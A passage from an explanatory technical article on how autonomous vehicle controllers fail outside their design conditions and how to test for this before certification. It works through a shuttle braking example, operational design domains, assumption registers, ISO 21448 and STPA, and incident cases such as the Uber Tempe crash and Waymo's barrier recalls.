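# How autonomous controllers fail outside their design conditions, and how to test for it before certification

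## What a controller assumes, and what brittleness means

An autonomous controller is software that turns sensor readings into actions, such as braking or steering, without a person choosing each action. These controllers drive robotaxis and shuttle buses, fly drones, and run spacecraft too far from Earth for people to steer by hand. Before a controller goes into service, it normally needs certification, a formal decision by an authority, or by the maker where the law allows, that people may use it. That decision rests largely on tests, which cover conditions that somebody thought of. A controller can pass every test and still fail when it meets an object its designers never considered, when several parts break at once, or when its surroundings change.

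### From sensor to brake

Engineers usually describe a controller as a chain of steps. The road-vehicle standard ISO 21448, *Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO, 2022), divides the chain into three steps (sense, plan, act) and has a separate clause on verifying each. Five steps work better for finding hidden assumptions. The controller senses (collects camera images and laser ranges), interprets (turns them into objects such as "pedestrian" or "kerb"), predicts where those objects will go, plans a path and a speed, and acts on the brakes and steering. Each step treats the previous step's output as roughly correct and adds its own assumptions.

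Sensing depends on assumptions about hardware that people rarely think of as part of the software. ISO's two examples are the optical properties of the windscreen in front of a camera and a mounting that vibrates enough to make a sensor's output noisy.

A controller's interpretation of what it senses depends on objects looking roughly as they did in the designers' examples. Philip Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about thirty years, recalls in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* an early perception system that had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing. Its training data apparently included neither rain nor construction zones, so it had no examples of people wearing yellow.

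To predict traffic, a controller makes assumptions about what other road users will do. In IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, M. L. Cummings, an engineering professor and former adviser to the US road-safety regulator, describes a crash in June 2022. A Cruise robotaxi began a left turn on a feasible path, then braked hard and stopped in the middle of the intersection. Its software had predicted that an oncoming car would turn, although a turn was physically impossible at that car's speed. The oncoming car went straight and hit the robotaxi.

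A planner can choose only among the manoeuvres its designers supplied. *Rethinking the Maturity of Artificial Intelligence in Safety-Critical Settings* (Cummings, 2021) describes a 2017 collision in Las Vegas between a truck and a driverless shuttle. The truck driver backed slowly towards the shuttle, expecting it to back up too, as a human driver would have done. The shuttle had no rule for this situation and could not drive in reverse.

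The last step, action, assumes that the vehicle will respond to a command as it did in development. For example, a steering loop tuned on dry asphalt may make the vehicle weave on a slick surface, where the tyres have less grip.

Some newer vehicles merge most of the chain into one "end-to-end" model trained to turn camera images directly into driving decisions. The assumptions remain, but testers can no longer check what a separate perception step passes to the planner. Delcore (2026), in *Safety Risk Framework for Autonomous Driving Systems Under Perception Degradation*, argues that existing assessment methods do not capture how the effects of a degraded image propagate through such a model to a driving decision.

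### Written rules and frozen models

Programmed autonomy is autonomous control whose way of responding is fixed before use. Engineers either write rules ("if an object lies in the path, brake") or train a model on examples and then freeze it, so it no longer learns after release. Many vehicles use both, with a trained model to label the object and written rules for what to do about it.

A tester can look for a programmer's assumptions in the code. If the programmer assumed that the road always offers a friction coefficient of 0.7, that number appears somewhere in the code. A missing rule is harder to notice than a wrong one, but a patient tester can still check whether any rule covers a reversing truck. A trained model has a great many numerical parameters, none of them labelled "grip", so the tester has to infer its assumptions from the training data, the record of how training went, and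 the model's behaviour on chosen inputs. It then becomes useful to ask how many examples of a thing the data contained. Koopman defines an edge case this way, as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however common it may be on the street, so heavy parkas are an edge case for a car that trained only in summer.

Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, describe a trade-off between rule-based systems, which are often more transparent and easier to verify, and learned systems, which typically scale better to complicated surroundings. Even transparent rules can surprise the people who wrote them when a few thousand of them interact.

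Freezing a model does make it easier to test. Given the same input, an unchanged model should give the same output, apart from small timing and rounding effects, so a test result stays valid while that version is in use. Alexis (2020), in *Towards a Science of Resilient Robotic Autonomy*, suggests that robots may have to keep learning in the field if engineers cannot build a fixed intelligence for every situation. That might close some gaps, but the system would keep changing after the certifier tested it. Frozen models have a milder form of this problem, because developers must keep retraining them as new vehicle types and construction zones appear, and each retraining produces a new version.

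### A shuttle on wet leaves

In a hypothetical example, a driverless shuttle carries people around a university campus at 10 m/s (36 km/h). Its brakes start to slow it 0.5 s after its sensors detect an obstacle. The sensors detect a low obstacle 20 m ahead.

During the reaction time the shuttle covers 10 × 0.5 = 5 m. After that the tyres slow it. On level ground the strongest possible deceleration is μg, where μ is the friction coefficient between tyre and road and g is 9.81 m/s². The total stopping distance at speed v with reaction time t is therefore

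$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2\mu g}$$

On dry asphalt, with μ = 0.7, the second term is 100 / 13.73 = 7.3 m, and the shuttle stops after 12.3 m with 7.7 m to spare. On wet leaves, with μ = 0.2, it is 100 / 3.92 = 25.5 m, and the shuttle would need 30.5 m. It has only 20, of which the reaction has already used 5. Over the remaining 15 m the brakes take off what they can, and the speed at impact is

$$v_{hit} = \sqrt{v^2 - 2\mu g \cdot 15} = \sqrt{100 - 58.9} \approx 6.4 \text{ m/s}$$

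or about 23 km/h.

The shuttle would have passed every dry test, but even a thousand passes would have shown nothing about braking on leaves. Harsher dry tests would not have helped much either. With the reaction time doubled to one second, the shuttle still stops on dry asphalt in 17.3 m, so a test team could reasonably have concluded that the margin was generous.

The shuttle could have avoided the collision by driving more slowly. At 7.9 m/s, it stops on the same leaves in just under 20 m. It was going too fast because somebody chose its speed on the assumption of dry grip.

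Whether the leaves were "outside the design conditions" depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the written set of conditions, such as place, weather, speed and traffic, in which a system is meant to work. A good ODD takes work to write. For example, an ODD that reads "paved campus roads, up to 10 m/s, no snow or ice" includes wet leaves even though nobody decided to include them.

### Nothing was broken

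The shuttle's sensors detected the obstacle, the software commanded full braking, and the brakes applied it. There was no fault, such as a dead sensor or a corrupted message. An older standard, ISO 26262, covers faults in a vehicle's electronics. According to ISO, it is based on the assumption that the intended function is safe as long as everything works. The shuttle's braking doesn't meet that assumption, because it is unsafe on leaves even when everything works.

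ISO calls this a functional insufficiency, a weakness of specification or performance that leads to harm although nothing is broken. In the shuttle, the weakness is that the specification allows speed to be set without regard to grip. It causes no hazardous behaviour until a triggering condition, here the wet leaves, activates it. In a larger system, a triggering condition can activate a weakness in one component, whose poor output, alone or combined with others, makes the whole vehicle behave dangerously.

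In March 2023 a Cruise robotaxi ran into the back of an articulated bus, which experts had thought almost impossible for a car with lidar (laser ranging), radar and cameras. According to Cruise's explanation, which Cummings relays in IEEE Spectrum, a model had predicted the position of the bus's rear end from the dimensions of an ordinary bus, and had rejected the lidar data that located it correctly. Tests that disconnected sensors one at a time would probably have missed this problem, because the sensors were working.

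The line between a fault and a functional insufficiency is not perfectly sharp. ISO concedes that a functional insufficiency could be called a systematic fault, meaning a mistake built into every copy of the product, and keeps the terms apart mainly because the remedies differ. Cruise itself referred to a faulty model. In practice, a tester has to choose between breaking something and leaving the system intact while changing its environment.

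### Brittleness

Brittleness is a sharp loss of performance just outside the conditions for which a system was designed and tested. Every system gets worse somewhere, so only a sharp loss counts as brittleness. David Woods of Ohio State University works in resilience engineering, the study of how organisations and technical systems cope with surprise. In *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2018), he observes that resources are finite, so every system has an envelope of conditions it can handle. A brittle system collapses rapidly when events push it past that envelope. He calls the opposite graceful extensibility, the ability to stretch by finding new resources or changing priorities when a surprise arrives at the boundary. In slides that the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2022), has put online, he reserves "robust" for the narrower ability to handle disruptions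 that the designers have modelled well.

The shuttle's boundary is easy to plot, since the formulas above give the outcome for any friction.

| Friction μ | Stopping distance | Outcome with the obstacle at 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 12.3 m | stops 7.7 m short |
| 0.50 | 15.2 m | stops 4.8 m short |
| 0.35 | 19.6 m | stops 0.4 m short |
| 0.33 | 20.4 m | hits at 1.7 m/s |
| 0.30 | 22.0 m | hits at 3.4 m/s |
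| 0.20 | 30.5 m | hits at 6.4 m/s |

The edge is at μ = 0.34. Between 0.35 and 0.33, the stopping distance grows by less than a metre, but the result changes from no contact to a collision at walking pace. Because impact speed follows a square root, it rises most steeply right at the boundary. Someone who tested only at 0.7 and 0.5 would see a gradual decline and might well extrapolate it.

Woods also suggests watching saturation, which is how much of a system's room for manoeuvre current demands have already used up. He has hospitals and engineering teams in mind as much as machines, but the idea also applies to the shuttle. To stop in the 15 m left after its reaction time, the shuttle must decelerate at 3.3 m/s². Dry asphalt allows 6.9 m/s², so the stop uses about half of the available deceleration. Wet leaves allow only 2.0 m/s², which is too little. A test report that recorded the fraction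 used, instead of just "pass", would at least have shown how far grip could fall before the shuttle began to fail the test.

In a plenary lecture for control engineers, Woods said that systems as designed are more brittle than their stakeholders realise, but fail less often than one would expect because people in various roles notice trouble and make up for the system's shortcomings. If the campus runs its shuttle for a year with an attendant who slows it down on bad mornings, a clean record is partly due to the attendant and is weak evidence of how the shuttle would perform alone.

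Cummings looks for the cause of the failure Woods describes. She calls an algorithm brittle when it cannot generalise or adapt to conditions outside a narrow set of assumptions. Her main case is machine perception. A vision model learns from tens of thousands of labelled images which arrangements of light-dark transitions, or edges, go with which label, though edges are only the lowest layer of what a modern network picks up. A small disturbance, such as snow over half a lane marking or a branch across a sign, can then break the match. One group of researchers used four black and white stickers to get a stop sign read as a 45 mph speed limit. People manage the snow because they also reason from the top down, filling in the line because they know that lanes continue. Cummings holds that machine learning lacks this top-down reasoning, that written rules are brittle too, and that combining rules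 with learning will not fix the brittleness.

The strong version of that claim dates from 2021, and developers now advertise the reverse. An interviewee of Tech Brew (2026) says a chief attraction of end-to-end models is that they can reason through scenes they have never encountered. Koopman doubts this and calls machine learning uneven at best at faking common sense. Delcore reports that end-to-end systems drive impressively in normal conditions but lose safety unpredictably in bad weather or when images are distorted or sensors fail. The newer models may well cope with a wider range of conditions, but Delcore's finding suggests that the boundary of that range is no easier to locate. Testers have to locate it whether or not the models can reason through new scenes.

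### Unanticipated, or impossible to anticipate

Conditions that designers did not anticipate fall into three groups, and each calls for its own sort of test.

An *unknown obstacle* is something the controller has no category for or puts in the wrong one. It can involve only ordinary objects. Koopman compares a pedestrian resting a hand on the pole of a fixed stop sign with a road worker holding a stop sign on a loose pole. Any decent training set will include pedestrians, poles and stop signs, but the car should stop and then go at the fixed sign, whereas it should wait at the road worker's sign until the worker turns it round.

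A *compound malfunction* is several things going wrong together when the designers had checked them only one at a time. For example, the shuttle's front camera might fail on the same morning that dirt covers its laser scanner. Weaknesses can combine in the same way without any fault. In an example from ISO, harm occurs only if a sensing weakness sends a car along a wrong path, the driver isn't paying attention, and the monitoring camera fails to detect the driver's inattention.

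In a *changed environment*, the controller is intact and the obstacles are familiar, but the surroundings that its behaviour relied on are different. Examples are the wet leaves and Koopman's damp road after rain, which falls between the dry and wet days in the training data and which a model may arbitrarily treat as either.

Calling a situation "unanticipated" means that the designers did not anticipate it, which is a much weaker claim than that it was impossible to anticipate. Accident reports and press statements tend to blur the two. In 2016 Joshua Brown died when his Tesla, driving on the company's Autopilot assistance system, ran into a truck that neither he nor the system reacted to. Breaking Defense describes Autopilot as effectively alone at that point, in a situation it was explicitly not designed to handle but which was "entirely predictable", since a driver who has watched a system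 work well for weeks will stop watching. Most documented cases also involve predictable situations. Trucks reverse in city streets every day, articulated buses run on published routes, people wear yellow in the rain, and city-wide power cuts are a known risk. Yoshida, in *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?*, quotes Koopman's point that if 98 per cent of a fleet of 1,000 cars cope when all the traffic lights go out, 20 are still in trouble at the same moment.

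Nearly everything looks predictable in hindsight, so a fairer standard is whether somebody had the information beforehand and the developers could have asked them for it. For example, the campus groundskeeper knows where and in which weeks the leaves collect, and the transit agency knows how long its buses are.

Even by that standard, the list is never complete. Koopman considers the number of edge cases infinite for practical purposes, because ordinary things combine in so many ways, and he thinks developers should ask whether they have caught enough of them to tolerate the rest. Developers may be able to foresee any one condition but not the full set. For the conditions they miss, a vehicle needs a safe way to abort its task, and often a runtime monitor, a separate component that checks the controller during operation and can override it.

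## Writing down the assumptions and looking for gaps

The shuttle's developers could have identified wet leaves as a hazard at a desk, before the first brake test, by describing the campus in measurable terms, writing down what the design assumes about it, and working out how each assumption could lead to harm. This analysis costs much less than time on a test track, and without it a test team has little reason to pick one test over another.

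### An ODD that somebody can measure

So far the shuttle's ODD reads "paved campus roads, up to 10 m/s, no snow or ice". Nobody can tell from that wording whether a given November morning falls within the ODD. A more useful ODD splits the description into attributes, sets a limit for each one, and names what the shuttle uses to check whether it is within that limit. The example below uses invented numbers.

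| Attribute | Limit | How the shuttle can check |
|---|---|---|
| Road | one named loop, paved, slope up to 2% | map and satellite position |
| Grip | μ of at least 0.35 | no check until it brakes hard |
| Rain | up to 5 mm per hour | rain sensor |
| Light | at least 10 lux at the road surface | camera exposure |
| Objects | pedestrians, cyclists, wheelchairs, cars, carts, dogs | classifier, for these classes only |
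| Connectivity | reply from the control room within 0.5 s | timer on the radio link |

The grip limit is sensible because at 0.35 the shuttle can just stop within 20 m. But the shuttle cannot measure grip before it needs to brake, so it will drive onto the leaves at full speed, outside its ODD, and nobody will get a warning. The object list has a similar weakness, because a classifier can only output the classes it has. It may label a student in a cardboard robot costume as a cart, or miss the student.

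Developers can repair such a row by substituting something the shuttle can check, such as the date and a map of the tree-lined stretches. They can also have a person inspect the route each morning, or cap the speed at 7.9 m/s under the trees so that grip matters less. (Even with good sensors, noticing in service that a vehicle has left its ODD is a hard problem of its own.)

Loose wording also lets people read the same ODD differently. If it allows "light rain", the camera team may test at 2 mm per hour and the brake team at 8, and both will report a pass. After a collision on leaves, the developer can argue that "paved roads" never included leaf-covered ones, while the university argues that it obviously did. *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems* (Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues, 2024) summarises a seminar of industry engineers and researchers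 who called the lack of specification and consistency in industry ODDs a critical issue.

### The assumption register

An ODD describes the surroundings but not what the design needs from them, so a team also needs an assumption register that lists those needs. In *A Systems Approach to Risk Management Through Leading Safety Indicators*, Nancy Leveson (2015), a safety engineer at MIT, builds a monitoring programme on such a list. She takes the idea from a planning method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. She wants people to look for assumptions that were wrong from the start and for those that have become wrong since.

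Each row should state an assumption specifically enough to be proved false. It should also give the part of the system that relies on the assumption, how people would notice if it failed, and a test designed to disprove it. Six rows for the shuttle follow.

| Assumption | Who relies on it | Sign of failure | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grip is at least 0.35 | speed planner | shuttle slows less than commanded | full braking on wet leaves |
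| Sensors detect a low obstacle at 20 m | emergency braking | logs show later detections | dark, ankle-high box in rain and low sun |
| Braking starts 0.5 s after detection | emergency braking | time stamps show a longer gap | crowd of 60 people, to load the computer |
| Every object belongs to a known class | motion prediction | labels flicker or vanish | objects the developers have not seen |
| Camera and laser scanner do not fail together | fallback | both give poor data in the same minute | same mud on both, then a cut in any shared power supply |
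| The radio link covers the whole loop | remote operator | late or missing replies | cut the link while the shuttle blocks a path |

The rows interact, because how late the shuttle can brake depends on friction. On dry asphalt, braking could start almost 0.8 s later than assumed and the shuttle would still stop in time. At a friction coefficient of 0.35, that margin shrinks to about 0.04 s. A reaction time that is safe on dry asphalt can therefore be too long on a slippery surface, so the crowd test is needed on both.

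Leveson would keep an assumption in the register if it could plausibly fail during the system's lifetime, even if failure seems unlikely, because estimates of likelihood have such a poor record. Before the Boeing 787 entered service, engineers assumed one lithium-ion battery event in 10 million flight hours, and two occurred in the first 52,000. She concedes that plausibility is arguably a form of likelihood, but choosing between "possible" and "impossible" leaves less room for error than inventing a probability. Events as implausible as a meteorite strike can be left out. The register will still be long, and a team with ten days of track time has to rank its rows. Severity and closeness to a known threshold seem a better basis for ranking than guesses about frequency.

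Each row also needs a date, because an assumption can stop being true. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, describes the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, in the Netherlands. Tests had shown that the plant's catalyst did not react with ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactors during a restart. The catalyst's composition later changed, but nobody repeated the tests. During the 2014 restart the two reacted, the pressure rose faster than the relief valves could handle, and a reactor exploded.

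Leveson's 2015 paper recommends planning "signposts", which are known future changes that may require revising the safety measures. For the shuttle, these would include leaf fall, new tyres, and the arrival of delivery robots on campus.

### ISO 21448 and its four areas

A register contains what the team happened to think of. Hazard analysis is a more systematic way to fill it. ISO 21448 sorts the scenarios within an ODD by whether the developers know of them and whether they are hazardous. Patel, Jung and Khatun (2025), in *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality*, list the four resulting areas:

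- Area 1, known and not hazardous: a pedestrian on dry asphalt.
- Area 2, known and hazardous: low sun that blinds the camera at one bend, once somebody has noticed it.
- Area 3, unknown and hazardous: the wet leaves, until somebody thinks of them.
- Area 4, unknown and not hazardous: a brass band on the path, for which the shuttle would in fact stop.

The work aims to reduce the risk in areas 2 and 3. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes the usual route for a single scenario. A simulated layout causes the navigation software to break a safety limit, which reveals an area 3 scenario. Engineers record the scenario, which moves it to area 2. They develop a mitigation, show that the remaining risk is acceptable, and move the scenario to area 1. For scenarios that nobody has found, developers need statistical evidence that the remaining risk is low enough.

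Much of this work is looking for triggering conditions. Analysts can start from a known weakness and ask what would activate it, or go through the conditions of the operating environment and ask what each would do to the vehicle. A condition found either way is only a candidate. According to *Safety of the Intended Functionality Concept Integration into a Validation Tool Suite* (2023), analysts can confirm it by running the function without the condition and then with it, comparing the results, and finding the value at which the condition starts to matter. The shuttle's table of stopping distances is such a comparison, with the threshold at a friction of 0.34.

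Developers can easily underestimate how often a triggering condition coincides with a dangerous scenario. According to *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data* (2024), ISO 21448 requires them to account for the dependence between the two. On the campus, leaves fall during term, when the paths are full, so multiplying the yearly share of days with fallen leaves by the yearly share of crowded hours would underestimate how often leaves and crowds coincide.

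### STPA and the command that comes too late

Leveson's System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from the harm and works backwards. It treats an accident as a failure of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) divides the analysis into four steps.

Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment, such as "the shuttle does not keep a safe distance from people". "Brake failure" is only one of many possible causes of that state, so listing it as the hazard would narrow the search too early.

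Next they draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands what and which information comes back. For each responsibility, they write down what information the controller needs and where it comes from. To stop before an obstacle, the shuttle's software needs the obstacle's distance, its own speed and the available grip. The laser scanner supplies the distance and the wheel sensors the speed, but nothing supplies the grip. The diagram shows this gap before anyone has built a shuttle.

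The third step is to look for unsafe control actions, which are commands that lead to a hazard in a particular context. The four types are shown here for the shuttle's brakes.

| Type | Example |
|---|---|
| Not given | no braking although a person stands in the path |
| Given | full braking on a clear road with a cyclist close behind |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | braking 15 m before an obstacle on leaves that require 25.5 m |
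| Stopped too soon or applied too long | brakes released on a slope while passengers are getting off |

A correct command can still be unsafe if it comes too late. In 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw on a wet runway, in a crosswind, with one side touching down first. To recognise a landing, the software relied on a load of 6.3 tons on each main landing-gear strut and wheels turning at 72 knots or more. One strut carried too little weight, and wheels were skidding on water. In a set of slides, Thomas (2018), Leveson's co-author on the handbook, gives delays of 4 seconds for the wheel brakes and 9 for reverse thrust, by which point the aircraft was 1,525 m down a 2,800 m runway. Two people died. The software had worked as designed, and Airbus later lowered the load threshold to 2 tons.

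In the last step, analysts write scenarios that explain each unsafe control action. The cause may be missing feedback, a poor requirement, a broken part, or a correct command that the brakes do not carry out. Each scenario can become a row in the register and then a test.

### What each analysis misses

ISO 21448 suggests STPA as one way to find triggering conditions, so a team can use the two together. Graubohm, Loba and colleagues (2023), in *Identifikation auslösender Umstände von SOTIF-Gefährdungen durch systemtheoretische Prozessanalyse*, tried the combination on a driverless car. They took one hazard, coming too close to a pedestrian, and two behaviours that could cause it, failing to brake to a stop and swerving out of the lane. From these they derived 14 unsafe control actions. They set aside two that involved errors by a remote driver and derived 103 loss scenarios from the other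 12.

Fifty-five of those could involve a triggering condition. The rest were mostly faults in control units or communication networks. ISO 21448 leaves these faults to ISO 26262, so a team that follows only ISO 21448 would not look for them. STPA also covers causes that combine a fault with the driving situation. *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) gives the example of a car that receives wrong signals because of lost communication while driving too fast on a highway.

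Graubohm and colleagues linked the 55 scenarios to 18 triggering conditions. Some of these conditions each affected more than 40 scenarios, which makes them good candidates for early tests.

STPA starts from a fixed list of hazards, so if analysts forget one kind of dangerous behaviour, they also miss every scenario that follows from it. Suppose the shuttle team lists "hits something" but forgets "stops and blocks an ambulance". The later steps won't reveal the omission, however carefully the team does them. An analyst who works forwards through weather conditions could well find it, by asking what the shuttle does when heavy rain blinds its sensors and noticing that it stops in a fire lane.

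Graubohm and colleagues point out that working forwards has the opposite weakness, because it starts from known triggering conditions and does little to find new ones. A long catalogue helps, and ISO's lists rain, sleet, hail, fog, falling snow and settled snow separately. For their trial, Graubohm and colleagues merged a longer list into rainfall, wet road, dirty road and dirty vehicle. Wet leaves would fit under "dirty road", but a tester reading that phrase would probably think of mud.

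### Listing what nobody has imagined

Nobody can list what they have not imagined, but several aids can extend a partial list. The evidence for them is uneven.

*Incident reports* show analysts what has gone wrong elsewhere, so they don't have to imagine it. But the reports cover only what has already happened, and Leveson adds that they usually reduce it to a simple chain of failures. They could still have been enough at Moerdijk, because the changed catalyst had caused similar incidents at other Shell sites. It is unclear from her account whether the plant's analysts ever learned of them.

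Outsiders know things that developers don't, as the groundskeeper does about leaves. *Expecting the Unexpected* (Marron, Limonad and colleagues, 2020) recommends talking to experts in the field and challenging colleagues to make the system fail. It also suggests imagining the system in a harder setting, then considering which of the problems there could also occur in the original one. For example, one could imagine a car meant for a quiet suburb driving through a medieval alley packed with tourists. For the shuttle, the harder setting could be graduation day. These suggestions are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure how many gaps they reveal.

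Structured prompts, such as STPA's four types of unsafe control action, make people consider cases they would otherwise skip. Graubohm and colleagues argue that the search therefore depends less on one person's experience than brainstorming does. They produced 103 scenarios using the prompts, but did not compare the result with an ordinary brainstorming session.

A team of experienced engineers examined a fertilizer plant using HAZOP, an older method that applies prompts such as "no flow" to each part of a process. Leveson reports that they produced 436 actions but missed a requirement to shut off a gas supply valve, and that this omission contributed to a hydrogen fire. Leveson invented a competing method and acknowledges that scientific comparisons of the two are rare and often flawed. Still, the case shows that experts can produce a long list of actions and miss a serious hazard.

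*Attribute combinations* take the least imagination to find, because a computer can generate them from the ODD. Six attributes with four values each give 4,096 combinations, but about twenty well-chosen tests can include every pair of values. For example, the shuttle's ODD allows both a friction of 0.35 and a downhill slope of 2 per cent. The slope reduces the usable friction by about 0.02, so the stopping distance grows from 19.6 m to 20.4 m and the shuttle hits the obstacle at 1.7 m/s. The method finds this failure only because somebody included friction as an attribute and tested its limit. Patel and colleagues note that a published method, which combines attributes and samples their values, also depends on expert choices.

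### Design principles for the unpredicted

Since some gaps will remain, Marron and colleagues also propose principles for designing systems that can react sensibly to events nobody predicted. They drew these principles from discussions with scientists and professionals and from a student workshop, but did not test whether systems built this way handle surprises better.

Some of the principles are general rules for behaviour, such as "when you cannot understand what is happening, slow down". Developers can define separately what counts as not understanding and what slowing down means for each machine. A car on a highway might reduce speed, while a delivery robot in a factory might stop at once. A robot could also probe an unknown object, perhaps by nudging it to see whether it is an empty box. It should detect when an action has failed and have other ways to finish its task, instead of repeating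 the action.

Other principles concern knowledge. The system should have access to an inventory of its own sensors and motors, check that they work before it needs them, and use basic facts about the world, such as how fast a person can walk. Marron and colleagues also want systems to learn from experience. This conflicts with freezing a model for certification unless the learning happens between releases.

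The remaining principles treat the machine as one participant among many. It can ask for help, respond to warnings from passers-by, let a control room override it, announce its intentions, and copy others. For example, if one lane is empty and the next holds a long queue, a driverless car should probably join the queue, because the empty lane is likely to be blocked.

Each principle has its own assumptions, which belong in the register. Asking for help requires a working radio link, and copying others requires that they understand the situation better than the controller does. The rule about slowing down works only if the controller can detect that it does not understand the situation. Marron and colleagues define an object as unexpected when the system has no category for it or cannot match it to one. The Cruise robotaxi that hit the articulated bus had correctly classified it as a bus,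 so a rule triggered by unfamiliar objects would probably not have slowed the robotaxi down.

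## Testing with obstacle types the controller has never seen

The shuttle's classifier has six object classes, but a campus contains many more kinds of object. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Li, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a perception model can label lidar returns from an object outside its classes, such as an armchair on a road, as road surface. A vehicle whose planner relied on this output would drive into the chair, even though no component had failed.

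### Where an unknown object gets lost

The controller can lose an object at any step between the sensor and the brakes.

Rain, dust and exhaust fumes produce stray laser returns, so developers often filter out small, isolated groups of points. Such filtering can also remove thin objects. If a scanner's beams are 0.2° apart, its scan lines are 7 cm apart at 20 m, and a taut chain 1 cm thick can fall between two of them. A sagging chain crosses a few lines and returns a few isolated points, which look like noise.

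If the points survive the filter, a classifier gives the object a score $f_k$ for each known class $k$. It then usually turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{f_k}}{\sum_j e^{f_j}}$$

These probabilities add up to 1, so unless the developers add a class for "none of these", the model has to give an unfamiliar object one of the labels it knows. Li and colleagues note that most lidar points in training data belong to roads and buildings, which biases a model towards those labels. But Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) found in *ProOOD* that models also often force odd objects into rare classes, such as labelling an item of clothing as a bicyclist.

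The next step, prediction, often depends on the label. Cars tend to follow lanes and pedestrians to cross at crosswalks, but an unknown object has no typical behaviour, so the software may predict that it will stay where it is. Finally, the planner selects which objects to respond to. Even when the system has located an object correctly, the vehicle may drive on because the planner has rated the object as harmless or likely to stay out of the way.

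### Tempe, second by second

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an SUV running Uber's experimental driving system killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs how the software responded to her. The road was dry and lit, and the system reported no sensor failure.

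| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the SUV's way |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the SUV's lane |
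| 1.2 | bicycle | in the SUV's lane |

The system already had classes for people and bicycles. But its designers had not considered pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk, and the system never labelled her as a pedestrian.

Two design rules then contributed most to the failure. Whenever an object's label changed, the software ignored its earlier positions when predicting its path. An object labelled "other" had no assumed destination, so the software treated it as stationary and disregarded it unless it was directly in the SUV's path. As a result, the software treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were either standing still or travelling along the next lane.

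At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned a path around the pedestrian. By 1.2 seconds steering could no longer avoid her, and the software classed the situation as an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By then the SUV could not avoid her, and the design did not allow full braking only to reduce the force of a collision. The SUV sounded an alert, began to slow gently, and hit her at about 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator, who was supposed to intervene, had been looking at her phone. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as a contributing factor.

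The software had time to stop the SUV. Uber limited non-emergency braking to a deceleration of 7 m/s², building up by at most 5 m/s³. Within those limits, a stop from the SUV's speed of 20 m/s takes about 42 m, ignoring any processing delay. The SUV had enough road to do this until roughly 2.2 seconds before impact. By then its sensors had been detecting the woman for more than three seconds, so the software would have passed a test that scored only detection.

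Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times before the crash. Uber then changed its software to keep an object's history when its label changes, treat crossing mid-block as a possible goal, and brake without the one-second wait. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact, which is encouraging, although the engineers already knew which case it had to pass.

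### Gates and chains

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles over collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers. It reported the recall to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025).

NHTSA had opened an investigation in May 2024, citing seven such collisions since December 2022. Waymo later reported nine more. Nobody was hurt. Waymo says its internal safety process had already identified these barriers as an area for improvement, and that updates were under way when the investigation began. A software release on 7 November 2024 "significantly reduced" the likelihood of a collision, and the whole fleet had it by 26 December, months before the formal recall. The last collision happened on 11 December, before the rollout was complete, and Waymo does not state which version that car was running.

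Waymo attributes the collisions to how its system detected the object or responded to it, and marks the cause as "not reported", so an outsider can't tell whether the software filtered out the chains or detected them and drove on. Either is plausible, given two later recalls. One involved cars that could detect a flooded lane and still not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). The other involved cars that could enter freeway construction zones because they failed to recognise them or prioritised avoiding other hazards (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026)).

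Two Waymo recalls in 2024 also involved objects as common as gates. InsideEVs, a car news site, lists them as vehicles under tow and pole-like objects. Developers can add training examples after they discover each failure, but Cummings calls this "finger-in-the-dyke engineering" and doubts that it is practical as a general remedy, because every new sensor and every new condition requires more data.

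### Stopping for things without naming them

A shuttle can stop for an object without identifying it. Class-free occupancy detection divides the space around the vehicle into small cubes, called voxels, and estimates only whether each one is occupied. If an occupied voxel lies in the shuttle's path, the shuttle brakes. The software can estimate the speed of a cluster of occupied voxels from its recent positions. In Tempe, a tracker of this kind would probably have kept the woman's position history, because it would have had no label to change.

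The method can still miss a 1 cm chain, which barely fills a 20 cm voxel, or a hole in the road, which fills none. It can also mistake a cloud of steam for a solid obstacle, because the steam fills hundreds of voxels. Developers often add class labels to the voxels so that the vehicle can treat steam and concrete differently, but this brings back the problem of fixed classes.

The other main approach keeps the classifier and calculates how poorly an object fits the known classes. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when it differs from the training data, and an OOD score is meant to be high for such inputs. Three such scores are common.

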